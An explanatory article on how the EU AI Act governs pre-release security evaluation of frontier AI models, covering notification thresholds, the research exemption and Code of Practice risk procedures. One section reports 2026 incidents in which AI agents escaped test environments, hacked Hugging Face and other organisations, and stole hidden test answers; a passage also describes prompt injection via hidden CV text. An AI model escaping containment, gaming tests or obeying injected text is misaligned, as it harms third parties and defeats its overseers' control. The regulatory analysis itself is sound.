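# Pre-market security evaluation of AI models under EU rules

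## What the EU means by evaluating a model before it reaches the market

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets the conditions under which companies may bring artificial intelligence to market. Most of its provisions concern finished products and services. A smaller part concerns general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do a wide range of tasks and which developers can build into many products. Companies that develop the most capable of these models have to test them, look for ways they could cause large-scale harm, and reduce the risk. Pre-market security evaluation is the part of that work that deals with security and happens before the model is available in the EU. Cyberattacks are its most pressing subject, because the strongest models can now find flaws in software and write the code to exploit them.

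The European Commission, the EU's executive, drew new attention to the subject on 7 July 2026 with its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The plan, numbered COM(2026) 577, is a communication, a statement of policy without legal force. It contains nine key actions, from patching open-source software to training security staff, and only the first three concern access to models and model testing. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told reporters that no new legislation would accompany it, according to the news site The Record. The Commission wrote in its press release, *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that under the AI Act "advanced AI models must be evaluated" before they are placed on the EU market, which means roughly before anyone first makes them available there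 in the course of business.

That sentence is in the passive, and the missing subject is the provider.

### Who evaluates, and who approves

The Act defines a provider as the company or other body that develops a model or system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), and to assess and mitigate the risks they find. A provider that has met its duties can release a model without an authority's approval, unlike a drug company, which needs a marketing authorisation before it can sell a new medicine in the EU.

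The European Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. The Action Plan lists what the Commission can do if a provider neglects its duties. It can request information, request access to the model in order to evaluate it, and require measures against a risk. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of global annual turnover and ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. None of these powers requires every new model to pass a check before it reaches the market.

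The European Commission's *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a European option for providers that need an outside evaluator. A footnote adds that this evaluator will not be a conformity assessment body, the kind of organisation that checks certain products against legal requirements before sale. On the web page that presents the plan, however, the Commission promises to strengthen "Europe's capacity to evaluate AI models" before they reach the market, which a reader could easily mistake for an official examination.

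Whether evaluation must happen before a model is launched is also less settled than the press release suggests. *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, Euronews, 2026) reports that technology companies dispute whether the rules apply before launch at all. Article 55 of the Act sets no time for the evaluation. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, so a company can argue that it has no regulated model until release day. However, recital 114, part of the explanatory text before the articles, calls for evaluation in particular before the first placing on the market. The Commission's reading is the more natural one, since an evaluation that starts after release comes too late for some of the harms it is supposed to find. But a recital guides the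 interpretation of a law and does not create a duty by itself, so a provider that evaluated late would have a legal argument.

Outsiders already test models before release. Bertuzzi noted that OpenAI and Anthropic have favoured evaluations with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, because it has no regulatory power. So the companies object more to a regulator overseeing the tests than to pre-release testing itself.

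### Models, systems and systemic risk

The Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A model is the trained component that turns an input into an output. It becomes part of a system when someone adds the rest of a working product, including at least a user interface. A chatbot, for example, is a system that combines a language model with accounts, filters and connections to other software. One model can be part of thousands of systems, most of them built by companies that had no part in training it.

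The distinction between a model and a product built on it determines who has which duties. The company that trained the model is responsible for the model, while a software firm that builds it into a recruitment tool is responsible for the tool as its provider. An AI company that offers both a model and its own chatbot is the provider of both and must follow two sets of rules.

The duty to evaluate in Article 55 applies only to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread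 at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products built on it and the people who use them. A model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software, and that anyone with an account can direct at a hospital or a power grid, fits this description. A recruitment tool that ranks one applicant unfairly also does harm, but that harm does not depend on the most advanced capabilities, and other parts of the Act deal with it.

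The Commission's plan uses the term "frontier AI" for the most advanced models available or under development. It takes its definition of frontier models and systems from the Cloud and AI Development Act, a separate law that the Commission has only proposed. The press release uses "advanced AI models". These terms cover much the same models, but the legal duties apply to the AI Act's category of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk.

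The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. For the first year the Commission could not enforce them, so a provider that skipped its evaluation broke the law but faced no penalty. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, less than four weeks after the Action Plan came out. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

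### What "security" refers to

A question about an AI model's security may concern how much the model could help a hacker, how well its owner guards it against theft, or how easily a stranger can trick the product it runs in. The AI Act deals with these in different places, and a good result on one is little evidence of a good result on the others.

A model's usefulness to an attacker is a matter of systemic risk. For example, Bertuzzi reported that, according to American security agencies, Anthropic's model Mythos had found exploitable vulnerabilities in highly sensitive US government systems within a few hours. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that such models can build exploits, meaning working attack code, in minutes or hours and at a fraction of the cost of having trained people search for flaws. Defenders can use the same ability to find and repair flaws, so the European Commission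 wants both to limit the misuse of such models and to gain access to them. An evaluation has to establish how strong the ability is and whether the provider's safeguards keep it from people who would misuse it. The findings may not hold for long. In its plan, the Commission cites research by the UK AI Security Institute on controlled cybersecurity tests, in which the length of the tasks that the best models complete without human help has been doubling over months rather than years.

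Article 55(1)(d) requires the provider to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The most valuable thing to protect is the weights, the numbers that training produces and that hold everything the model has learned. An intruder who copies them can run the model on other machines, where the provider cannot suspend accounts or filter requests, and can retrain it until it stops refusing harmful requests. The theft leaves the model's capabilities unchanged but removes most of the provider's measures against misuse. Weak protection of the weights can therefore invalidate a favourable assessment of the safeguards.

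A provider that releases an open-weight model chooses to give up control over who uses it, because anyone can download the weights. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* that the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, has been studying such models on its own secure computers without asking the developers for special access or licences. Criminals can use open-weight models without permission just as easily. Evaluation before release therefore matters more for these models, since the provider cannot recall the copies afterwards.

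Article 15 covers a finished system's resistance to attack. It applies to high-risk AI systems, meaning those in uses or products that the Act lists as high-risk. The European Commission's online overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as one example. An applicant could add a line to her CV in white letters on a white background, telling the software to rank her first, and the software might obey. This is prompt injection, in which a system follows text as a command when it should only read it. The plan names it among the AI-specific risks that organisations must assess, alongside adversarial attacks and the poisoning of data and models, in which an attacker tampers with the training material or the model. The weakness in the CV sorter is in how the product handles text from strangers, and it can exist even if the model inside is far too weak to help a hacker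 and its weights are safe. Article 15 does not bind anyone yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 regulation amending the Act, postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

The Commission's references to evaluating advanced models for cybersecurity before release mainly concern what a model could help an attacker do and the safeguards against that use. The model's provider has a separate duty to protect the weights. The provider of a recruitment tool is responsible for dealing with prompt injection into that tool, although a model that readily follows hidden instructions makes this harder.

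### The evaluation capacity, the access blueprint and the testing platform

The first three key actions of the plan all involve people trying out powerful models, but only the evaluation capacity would help providers meet their duties under the AI Act, by testing models for systemic risk and checking whether the safeguards work. The European Commission told the press that it expects the capacity to be operational in 2027. In the plan itself, the Commission promises only to support setting it up that year.

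The blueprint covers who gets to use the most capable models for defence. Some providers first release a model with strong cyber abilities to a few chosen organisations. The European Commission accepts that safety may justify this, but objects that the criteria and procedure are often opaque and that the decisions are often made outside Europe. It therefore plans to publish guidance with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, on how providers can grant access to European organisations. The blueprint is meant to include criteria for different kinds of applicant (EU institutions, national authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, security companies, researchers), security conditions to keep this access from creating undue risk, and a mechanism to speed up admission. Providers would give early notice of planned access programmes, and organisations that already have a model would share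 what they learn.

Recent events explain the interest. ENISA and other European authorities obtained restricted access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's access programme, only after intense lobbying, as Bertuzzi reported. ENISA received the next version, Mythos 5, three months after Anthropic had released it to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). In the meantime, the US government had imposed and then lifted export controls on Anthropic's advanced models. The Commission therefore wants the blueprint to include contingency measures in case a provider or a foreign government withdraws access, and it will explore joint purchasing with the member states.

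The blueprint will create no new obligations for providers, who can still refuse access. It is linked to the AI Act indirectly, through the Code of Practice, a voluntary code that providers can use to show that they meet their duties for models. The code treats releasing a model in stages as one possible safeguard, and the blueprint would describe how to do that with European recipients. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Virkkunen presented the blueprint as help for both sides in settling who gets access and on which terms. Bertuzzi concluded that Brussels is reduced to negotiating for access, which is a fair judgement of this part of the plan.

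ENISA and the JRC are responsible for the testing platform, a secure environment in which operators of critical infrastructure and public authorities can test how well AI performs defensive work such as scanning for vulnerabilities, repairing them and responding to incidents. It will include cyber ranges, which are simulated copies of networks where mistakes do not damage real systems. The European Commission prefers to extend existing ranges and build new ones only for sectors that have none. Participants will bring their own access keys for the models, use their own tools, pay their own costs and be responsible for their own test methods. ENISA will control admission, in coordination with the JRC, and will collect aggregated results.

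The Commission states in the plan that the platform is not meant for evaluating models for compliance with the AI Act, because the two kinds of test have different purposes and need different skills and resources. A cyber defence test shows whether a model or system suits a particular security task. A compliance evaluation has to assess the risks that stem from the model and how well the provider's measures contain them. For example, if a hospital tries out a model on a simulated copy of its network and the model misses half the flaws, the hospital knows the tool is not good enough for its purposes and can stop testing. Someone assessing systemic risk has to keep testing, because a determined attacker with better tools and more attempts might get much more out of the same model. That assessor also has to try to break the safeguards, which the hospital has no reason to do.

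The platform's design also suits a buyer, but it would be a poor basis for judging a model before it reaches the market. Participants who choose their own methods will produce results that are hard to compare across models. Since they bring their own keys, they can test only models to which a provider has already given them access, often after release.

The tests of Chinese models should not be counted as pre-market security evaluations either. The JRC's study also covers leading American and European systems and looks at the models' abilities, shortcomings and risks, but Stanciuc reported that a Commission official told Politico that safety and security are not its main focus. ENISA is separately testing a couple of Chinese models and has access to advanced models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

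On 9 October 2026, Stanciuc reported that ENISA and the JRC were still building the platform and that it was due by the end of the year. The Commission set a deadline of the fourth quarter of 2026 for the blueprint.

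## Notifying the Commission and the moment a model counts as placed on the market

A company that plans a very large model has to tell the Commission about it long before release, and usually before training starts. Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act set out which models count as having systemic risk and how the Commission learns of them. The July 2026 amendments did not change either article, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

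### The compute threshold and the two-week deadline

A model enters the category automatically if it has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also decide to add a model if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Article 51(2) uses the amount of computation as a stand-in for a model's capabilities, because nobody can measure them before the model exists. If training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications), the Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can change this threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, as hardware and training methods improve. Under Article 52(1), the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met".

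Suppose, as an invented example, that a company plans a language model with 400 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It will train the model on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain an approximation for models of this kind:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 stands for roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to change the parameters. For the invented model, 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) is 3.6 × 10^25 operations, or 3.6 times the threshold. A steady 90-day run performs 4 × 10^23 operations a day and reaches 10^25 around day 25.

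However, the two weeks start well before day 25. Companies reserve the chips for such a run in advance, so this one knows the total compute before training begins. The Commission therefore expects providers to estimate the compute before the large pre-training run, the main run in which a model acquires its general abilities, and to notify within two weeks if the estimate is over the threshold. If the company settles its plan on 1 March and starts training on 1 April, it has to notify by 15 March. It crosses the threshold around 25 April and finishes training on 29 June. If it counted the two weeks from the crossing, it would notify on 9 May, almost eight weeks late.

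The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% in the compute estimate. For the hypothetical model, that gives a range of about 2.5 to 4.7 × 10^25, which is entirely above the threshold. A provider can also estimate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed actually used. By the Commission's sample figures, about 9,400 H100 chips would complete the hypothetical run in 90 days. A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold does not have to notify the Commission yet, but it must keep tracking the total throughout the model's life.

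The formula covers only the main run, while the threshold applies to cumulative compute. The provider must add later fine-tuning and the compute used to generate non-public synthetic training data, including discarded samples. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments, and the compute that trained a "teacher" model for distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a stronger one. A distilled model can therefore inherit much of the stronger model's ability and still stay under 10^25. The presumption would not cover such a model, so the Commission would have to use its power of decision.

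The notification is short. It gives the estimate, to two significant figures, and describes how the provider arrived at it. Providers submit it through EU SEND, the European Commission's platform for their confidential documents. It need not contain test results, because the evidence on risks and safeguards comes later. Providers that follow the Code of Practice present that evidence in the Model Report.

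### What the Commission can do with a notification

Notification starts no waiting period and grants no permission. Companies that notify the Commission of a large merger normally have to wait for its clearance before they complete the deal. Article 52 contains nothing of the kind, so the invented company can start training on 1 April even if the Commission has not replied, and can later release the model without a reply too. The notification gives the AI Office several months' warning that a powerful model is coming. (It is also unrelated to "notified bodies", the organisations that check certain high-risk AI systems.)

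A provider can use the notification to argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof and must submit what it knows about the model's abilities, including forecast test scores if training is unfinished. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification. Because the most advanced models keep improving, the argument should become easier to make for a model only slightly over a fixed threshold, until the Commission raises the threshold.

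A provider cannot rebut the presumption by pointing to its safeguards. If a model can write attack code but refuses to, the European Commission still treats the risk as present and the refusals as mitigation. Otherwise, a provider could use untested safeguards to avoid the duty to test them.

Presenting such arguments does not suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider, but the provider must notify again if the relevant facts change substantially. The Commission must give the provider a hearing before rejecting the arguments. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, after a rejection the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a provider that paused its risk assessment while waiting for an answer would already be in breach.

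The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk when nobody has notified it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. It uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The provider's duties then begin when the Commission informs it of the designation. If a provider concealed a model that was over the threshold, the duties apply retroactively and the Commission can fine the provider for failing to notify. A provider that disagrees with a designation based on the Annex XIII criteria can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons. The Commission must also publish and update a list of models with systemic risk.

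All of this depends on figures that the provider calculates itself. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell had asked the EU, in an open letter to its leaders, to build the capacity to verify such claims, naming compute use and evaluation results. The request is reasonable, because an outsider can see when a company has released a model but can only guess how much computation went into it.

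### When a model reaches the EU market

Under Article 3, a provider places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not it charges. The Commission's guidelines list the usual forms of supply: a download, a cloud service, an application programming interface (a connection through which customers' software uses the model), a copy on a customer's own machines, or a chatbot or app that contains the model. The Commission will base its enforcement on these guidelines, although they do not bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

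The definition sets no minimum number of customers. On its plain wording, a provider places a model on the market even if it only admits a single European bank to a restricted access programme on commercial terms. A public launch a few months later would then only widen the supply of the same model, and an evaluation timed for that launch would come too late. It is less clear whether free access for a public agency counts, because the supply must still form part of a commercial activity.

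A programme limited to American partners does not place the model on the EU market. A provider can therefore postpone placement by leaving Europeans out, but European defenders then lack the access that the Commission wants them to have. The postponement ends if an American partner builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU. The original developer then counts as the model's provider, unless it has clearly and unequivocally ruled out distribution and use in the EU, in which case the partner takes on the provider's duties.

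Updates raise a different problem, because a model can be placed on the market only once. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model, from the start of that run until the model is no longer used. A version that gains much stronger hacking skills through further training on the same base is therefore not a new model and has no market entry of its own. The provider must still assess risks continuously, with more thorough checks before key decisions, and releasing a much stronger version is surely one of those. The duty to evaluate such a version before release comes from this continuous assessment, so "before placing on the market" describes it poorly. Under the single-model approach, later versions of a model that reached the market before August 2025 also share its transition deadline of August 2027.

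When another company modifies a model, the Commission uses a rough compute test to decide whether that company becomes a provider. It does if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, which for the invented model is 1.2 × 10^25 operations. If the company cannot know or estimate the original figure, and the original model has systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25. A modifier over the limit has to notify the Commission and take on the duties for a model with systemic risk. The Commission concedes that few modifications are currently that large. Removing a model's refusals can take far less compute, so someone who does this to an open-weight model will normally fall below the limit, even though the change may matter more for security than a large amount of harmless extra training. The one-third threshold is only indicative, and the Commission could still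 argue that such a change significantly alters the model's systemic risk.

An open-weight model counts as placed on the market when its developer uploads the weights to a public repository from which people in the EU can download them. The provider is the developer, not the company that hosts the repository. Open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation rules unless they have systemic risk, in which case they are subject to the same notification, evaluation and documentation rules as closed models with systemic risk.

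The Commission also regards a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. This would cover an insurer that used its own unreleased model to decide claims, but probably not an AI company that used an unreleased model only for research. If that model also wrote and maintained the software behind the company's commercial service, it would arguably be essential to that service, though calling this "supply", the word in Article 3(10), is a stretch.

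### The exemption for research and testing

Article 2(6) exempts models that serve only scientific research and development, which covers a university experiment but not a model that a company intends to sell. Article 2(8) is much broader. It excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the provider places it on the market, except testing in real-world conditions. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) contains a similar exclusion.

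Read literally, these provisions mean that the Act begins to apply on the day a model is released. The provider would need an adequate risk assessment by then, but an incident in its laboratory before then would not breach the Act. A developer that never released its model would not be a provider, because the definition of a provider includes placing a model on the market.

Other provisions are difficult to reconcile with that reading. Article 52(1) requires providers to notify the Commission as soon as they know that a model will meet the threshold, and recital 112 adds that they can know this before training ends. This duty would make little sense if the law did not apply to models in development. Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its release and use. The Commission expects risk assessment to begin when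 the large pre-training run starts. If the duties for models with systemic risk apply once a model crosses the threshold, as the Commission's FAQ states, the invented company becomes subject to them on day 25, 65 days before training ends.

Article 52 is the best evidence for this wider reading, because it is binding and clearly provides for unfinished models. The word "development" in Article 55 is weaker evidence, since providers continue to develop models after release. Guidelines, a FAQ and recitals cannot override an article, and Article 2(8) explicitly mentions testing and development.

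The provisions are most consistent if early notification is a specific exception to Article 2(8), and if a provider's compliance at release otherwise depends on the risk assessment it has carried out by then. On this interpretation, the exemption does not remove the duty to evaluate before release, because a provider that has done nothing by release day has not assessed the risks. It remains doubtful whether the Commission can punish a company for an accident during a test, especially a test of a model the company has not released.

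### The 2026 escapes from test environments

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer, had left a secure test environment and reached the internet. They broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and took the hidden answers to their test. On 31 July, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's models had hacked into three other organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the European Commission's inquiries, which have since become the first real dispute over how far the Act applies to testing.

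Whether the exemption applies depends partly on which models were involved. The Next Web reports that one of OpenAI's two models was its flagship, Sol. If Sol was already available in the EU at the time, OpenAI was not testing it "prior to" market entry. In Anthropic's case, an unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found six problematic runs in three incidents, the earliest in April. It names the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unnamed internal research model. These details need better confirmation. Mythos 5 went to selected partners first, so its status would depend on whether any of them was a commercial customer in the EU when the model was tested. Even the internal model might not qualify for the exemption. If Anthropic developed it from the same pre-training run as a model already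 on the EU market, the Commission's guidelines would treat the two as one model.

The exemption's exception for real-world testing is hard to apply here, even though the agents reached real systems. Article 3(57) defines such testing as the temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and verify conformity. A company whose agent escapes has not set out to do any of that. MLex (2026) reported that it is unclear how the exception applies to a model that escapes a supposedly contained environment. Even if the exemption covers such accidents, Article 2(8) still requires testing to comply with other applicable EU law.

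Providers of models with systemic risk must also document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, under Article 55(1)(c). The Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, by outcomes such as a death, serious harm to property or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Commission applies those outcomes to models and adds serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its infrastructure, including cyberattacks, theft of the weights and self-exfiltration (a model copying its own weights out). The Commission seems to have had attacks on the provider in mind. But an attack by the provider's own model on another company is at least "related to the model", and a regulator would have good reason to want it reported.

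OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act, according to a report linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. This suggests OpenAI thought the reporting duty might apply, but a company can report as a precaution without conceding that the Act covers its tests.

The Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Uuk reported that in November the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment,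 security and safety practices.

Whether practices changed may matter most for any penalty. The incidents became public before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, although the duties already applied to newer models. In its guidelines, the Commission announced fines for providers that are "not fully compliant on that date". A company could argue that a single failure in the spring or early summer was over by then, but it would have more trouble arguing this about a poor risk assessment method it was still using in August.

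On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, as Stanciuc recounted two days later. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, despite the exemption. That theory relies on the wider reading of the Act, which lawyers had disputed in October. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The investigations could open in December or be delayed until January.

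## What a provider must assess and report before release

The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic are largely about how they assess their models' risks. The AI Act requires this assessment in two points of Article 55(1). Point (a) requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and to carry out and document adversarial testing. Point (b) requires the provider to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources. Point (b) is wider. A test can show that a model writes working attack code, but the risk also depends on who will have access, what the safeguards stop and how well the likely victims can defend themselves.

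The Act does not name the tests or set a limit on the risk. CSET (2025), a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University, called it "relatively vague" on how providers should carry out these duties. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote, supplies a procedure. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) caution in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so it carries less legal weight than a harmonised standard would. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the full text with a statement by the experts who led the drafting. They assumed that the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

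The provider makes nearly every decision in the procedure. External evaluators contribute evidence and the AI Office receives documents, but the provider writes its own criteria, judges the results and decides whether to release the model.

### Writing the framework

The provider starts with a Safety and Security Framework, a document that explains how it manages systemic risk across its models. The framework sets out when the provider will run quick extra tests during a model's life, how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, which safeguards it will need as models grow more capable, and who is responsible. It also states when the provider expects to have a model more dangerous than any it has now, and describes any influence that governments or other outsiders have on its decisions to proceed.

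The provider must confirm the framework, which means completing its internal approvals, within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. The two-week deadline comes first only if the provider releases the model within six weeks of notifying. The invented company that notified the Commission on 15 March therefore has until 12 April. Its training run started on 1 April, so it must commit to its criteria long before it has a finished model to test. Within five business days of confirming the framework, the provider must give the AI Office unredacted access to it. After release, the provider reviews the framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if, for example, a serious incident casts doubt on it.

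A company without such a document can start from a sample framework published by METR (2025), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. The sample is based mainly on the chapter and includes example wording and blanks to fill in.

The most important part of the framework is its risk tiers. Under Measure 4.1, the provider must define them in terms of what a model can do, make them measurable and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. A provider may use other criteria for some risks, but not for cyber offence. The invented company might write these tiers:

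| Tier | What the model can do without expert help | What the company must have in place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exploit publicly known flaws | Training to refuse harmful requests |
| 2 | Find and exploit unknown flaws in poorly protected systems | Filters on requests and answers, and monitoring of accounts |
| 3 | Find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems | Proof that the safeguards withstand skilled attackers, or access for vetted organisations only |
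| 4 | Do the same against many well-protected systems at once | No release |

To make tier 3 measurable, the company defines it as starting when the model carries out complete attacks on at least 20% of a set of well-protected test systems. The company itself chose the 20% threshold, the four tiers and the rule against releasing a tier 4 model.

### From a list of risks to an estimate

The provider next lists the risks that could stem from the model. It draws on past incidents and near misses, what it knows about similar models, and relevant information from the AI Office and the scientific panel. It has some discretion over what to list, but must always include four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; harmful manipulation of people; and cyber offence. The Code describes cyber offence as enabling large-scale, sophisticated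 attacks, for instance by making them much easier for unskilled people or by increasing the damage that skilled attackers can do.

For each risk, the provider decides how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them. In one scenario for the invented model, a criminal gang with ordinary programming skills might open an account, use the model to find an unknown flaw in scheduling software that hundreds of hospitals use, and lock the hospitals' systems for ransom.

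Testers must draw at least as much ability out of the model as the attackers in the provider's chosen scenario could. A provider that considers only amateur attackers can therefore justify weaker tests than one that also considers a foreign intelligence service.

Once the scenarios are settled, the provider evaluates the model, normally with external evaluators as well as its own staff. The Code requires methods that are at least state of the art, including some open-ended testing for abilities nobody had thought to measure. The evaluation produces scores and records of what the model did. Suppose the invented model faces 40 well-protected systems and completes an attack on 5 of them, or 12.5%.

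To get from that score to the risk to a hospital, the provider has to model how the ability could lead to harm, including whether the gang could open an account, whether the company would notice what it was doing, and whether the hospitals would repair the flaw in time. The provider then estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The Code accepts a verbal score such as "moderate", a place in a matrix of probability and impact, or a percentage range combined with a range of damage in euros. The invented company rates the hospital attack "likely, high impact" if it sells the model to everyone without safeguards. Another competent team might choose "possible", because the estimate depends on assumptions about criminals and hospitals that the test did not examine.

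### From the estimate to a decision

The model's 12.5% success rate is below the 20% at which tier 3 begins, but a score from only 40 test systems is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 26%, so the real success rate could well be above 20%. The testers may also have failed to draw out the model's full ability, and customers may later connect it to better tools.

The Code therefore requires a safety margin that allows for weaknesses in the tests, later gains in capability and the chance that someone gets around the safeguards. The provider chooses the size of the margin. If the invented company's framework treats tier 3 as reached at 10%, the model is in tier 3.

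The company first hopes to rely on filters and refusals, which would let it sell the model to everyone. Its testers get past both within a week, so the estimate stays at "likely, high impact", which is unacceptable under the company's criteria. It then restricts access to vetted security firms and repeats the assessment. The gang would now have to steal a customer's account or deceive the vetting staff, so the estimate falls to "unlikely, high impact", which is acceptable under the framework. The company can release the model to those firms, but not to the public.

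Under Measure 4.2, a provider that follows the Code may release a model, or continue developing or using it, only if it has found both the individual risks and the overall risk acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

The company also has to consider theft, because someone who stole the model could use it without passing the company's vetting. It must specify which attackers its security is meant to stop. These have to include insiders, as well as outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. A model is exempt from the Code's security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one.

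OpenAI's handling of its model Astra is an example of a test result leading to a tier. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. After more tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model did meet the threshold. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without a human directing it at every stage. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level.

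The designation led to stronger safeguards, and OpenAI then released the model as GPT-6 Astra. The invented company would have put a model like that in tier 4 and kept it off the market. The Code allows either policy if the provider can justify it. But if a model reaches a framework's highest tier, the provider has to define a higher one, because at least one tier must remain unreached.

### Who inside the company should object

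The people who build and sell a model have an interest in finding its risks acceptable. Commitment 8 of the Code addresses this by dividing responsibility for risk within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) analyses the commitment legally and compares it to good practice in other safety-critical industries. The study concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification. That measure distinguishes four responsibilities: ownership of the risk, support and monitoring, assurance, and oversight.

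The Code includes a template for who is responsible for risk. Executives such as the head of research or the head of product own the risks their work creates. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors risk management and must not also run research or product development. The head of internal audit, or someone in a similar role, gives the board assurance that the risk management process is adequate, and a board committee oversees the whole arrangement.

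Under this allocation, the chief risk officer should be the first to challenge a release, because that officer is close enough to the work to see the test results in time and is not responsible for the launch. If the head of product insists on releasing, the dispute should go to the board committee. An auditor can show that the company skipped a test or ignored its own criteria, but may only discover this after the launch.

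The Code gives none of these people a veto, but it requires the company to provide them with suitable staff, money, information and computing power. Without these resources, a risk officer who could not have a doubtful test repeated would have little evidence to support an objection. The company must also promote a healthy risk culture. The Code's examples include letting staff challenge risk decisions and not retaliating against those who report concerns to the authorities.

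### The Model Report

The provider makes its case for release to the AI Office in a Model Report. The provider must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, how large the safety margins are, and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate its argument. The report describes the model, the safeguards and their limitations, and includes all test results relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The provider also compares the risk when safeguards are in place to what the model can do when testers draw out its full ability. For the invented model, the provider would report the 5 successful attacks, the 10% margin, the failed filters and the decision to restrict access.

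A provider must write the report before it places the model on the market and give the AI Office access to the report by then. It may redact only what applicable national security laws require. For the invented company, the deadline is the day the first vetted security firm in the EU gets access to the model as a commercial customer.

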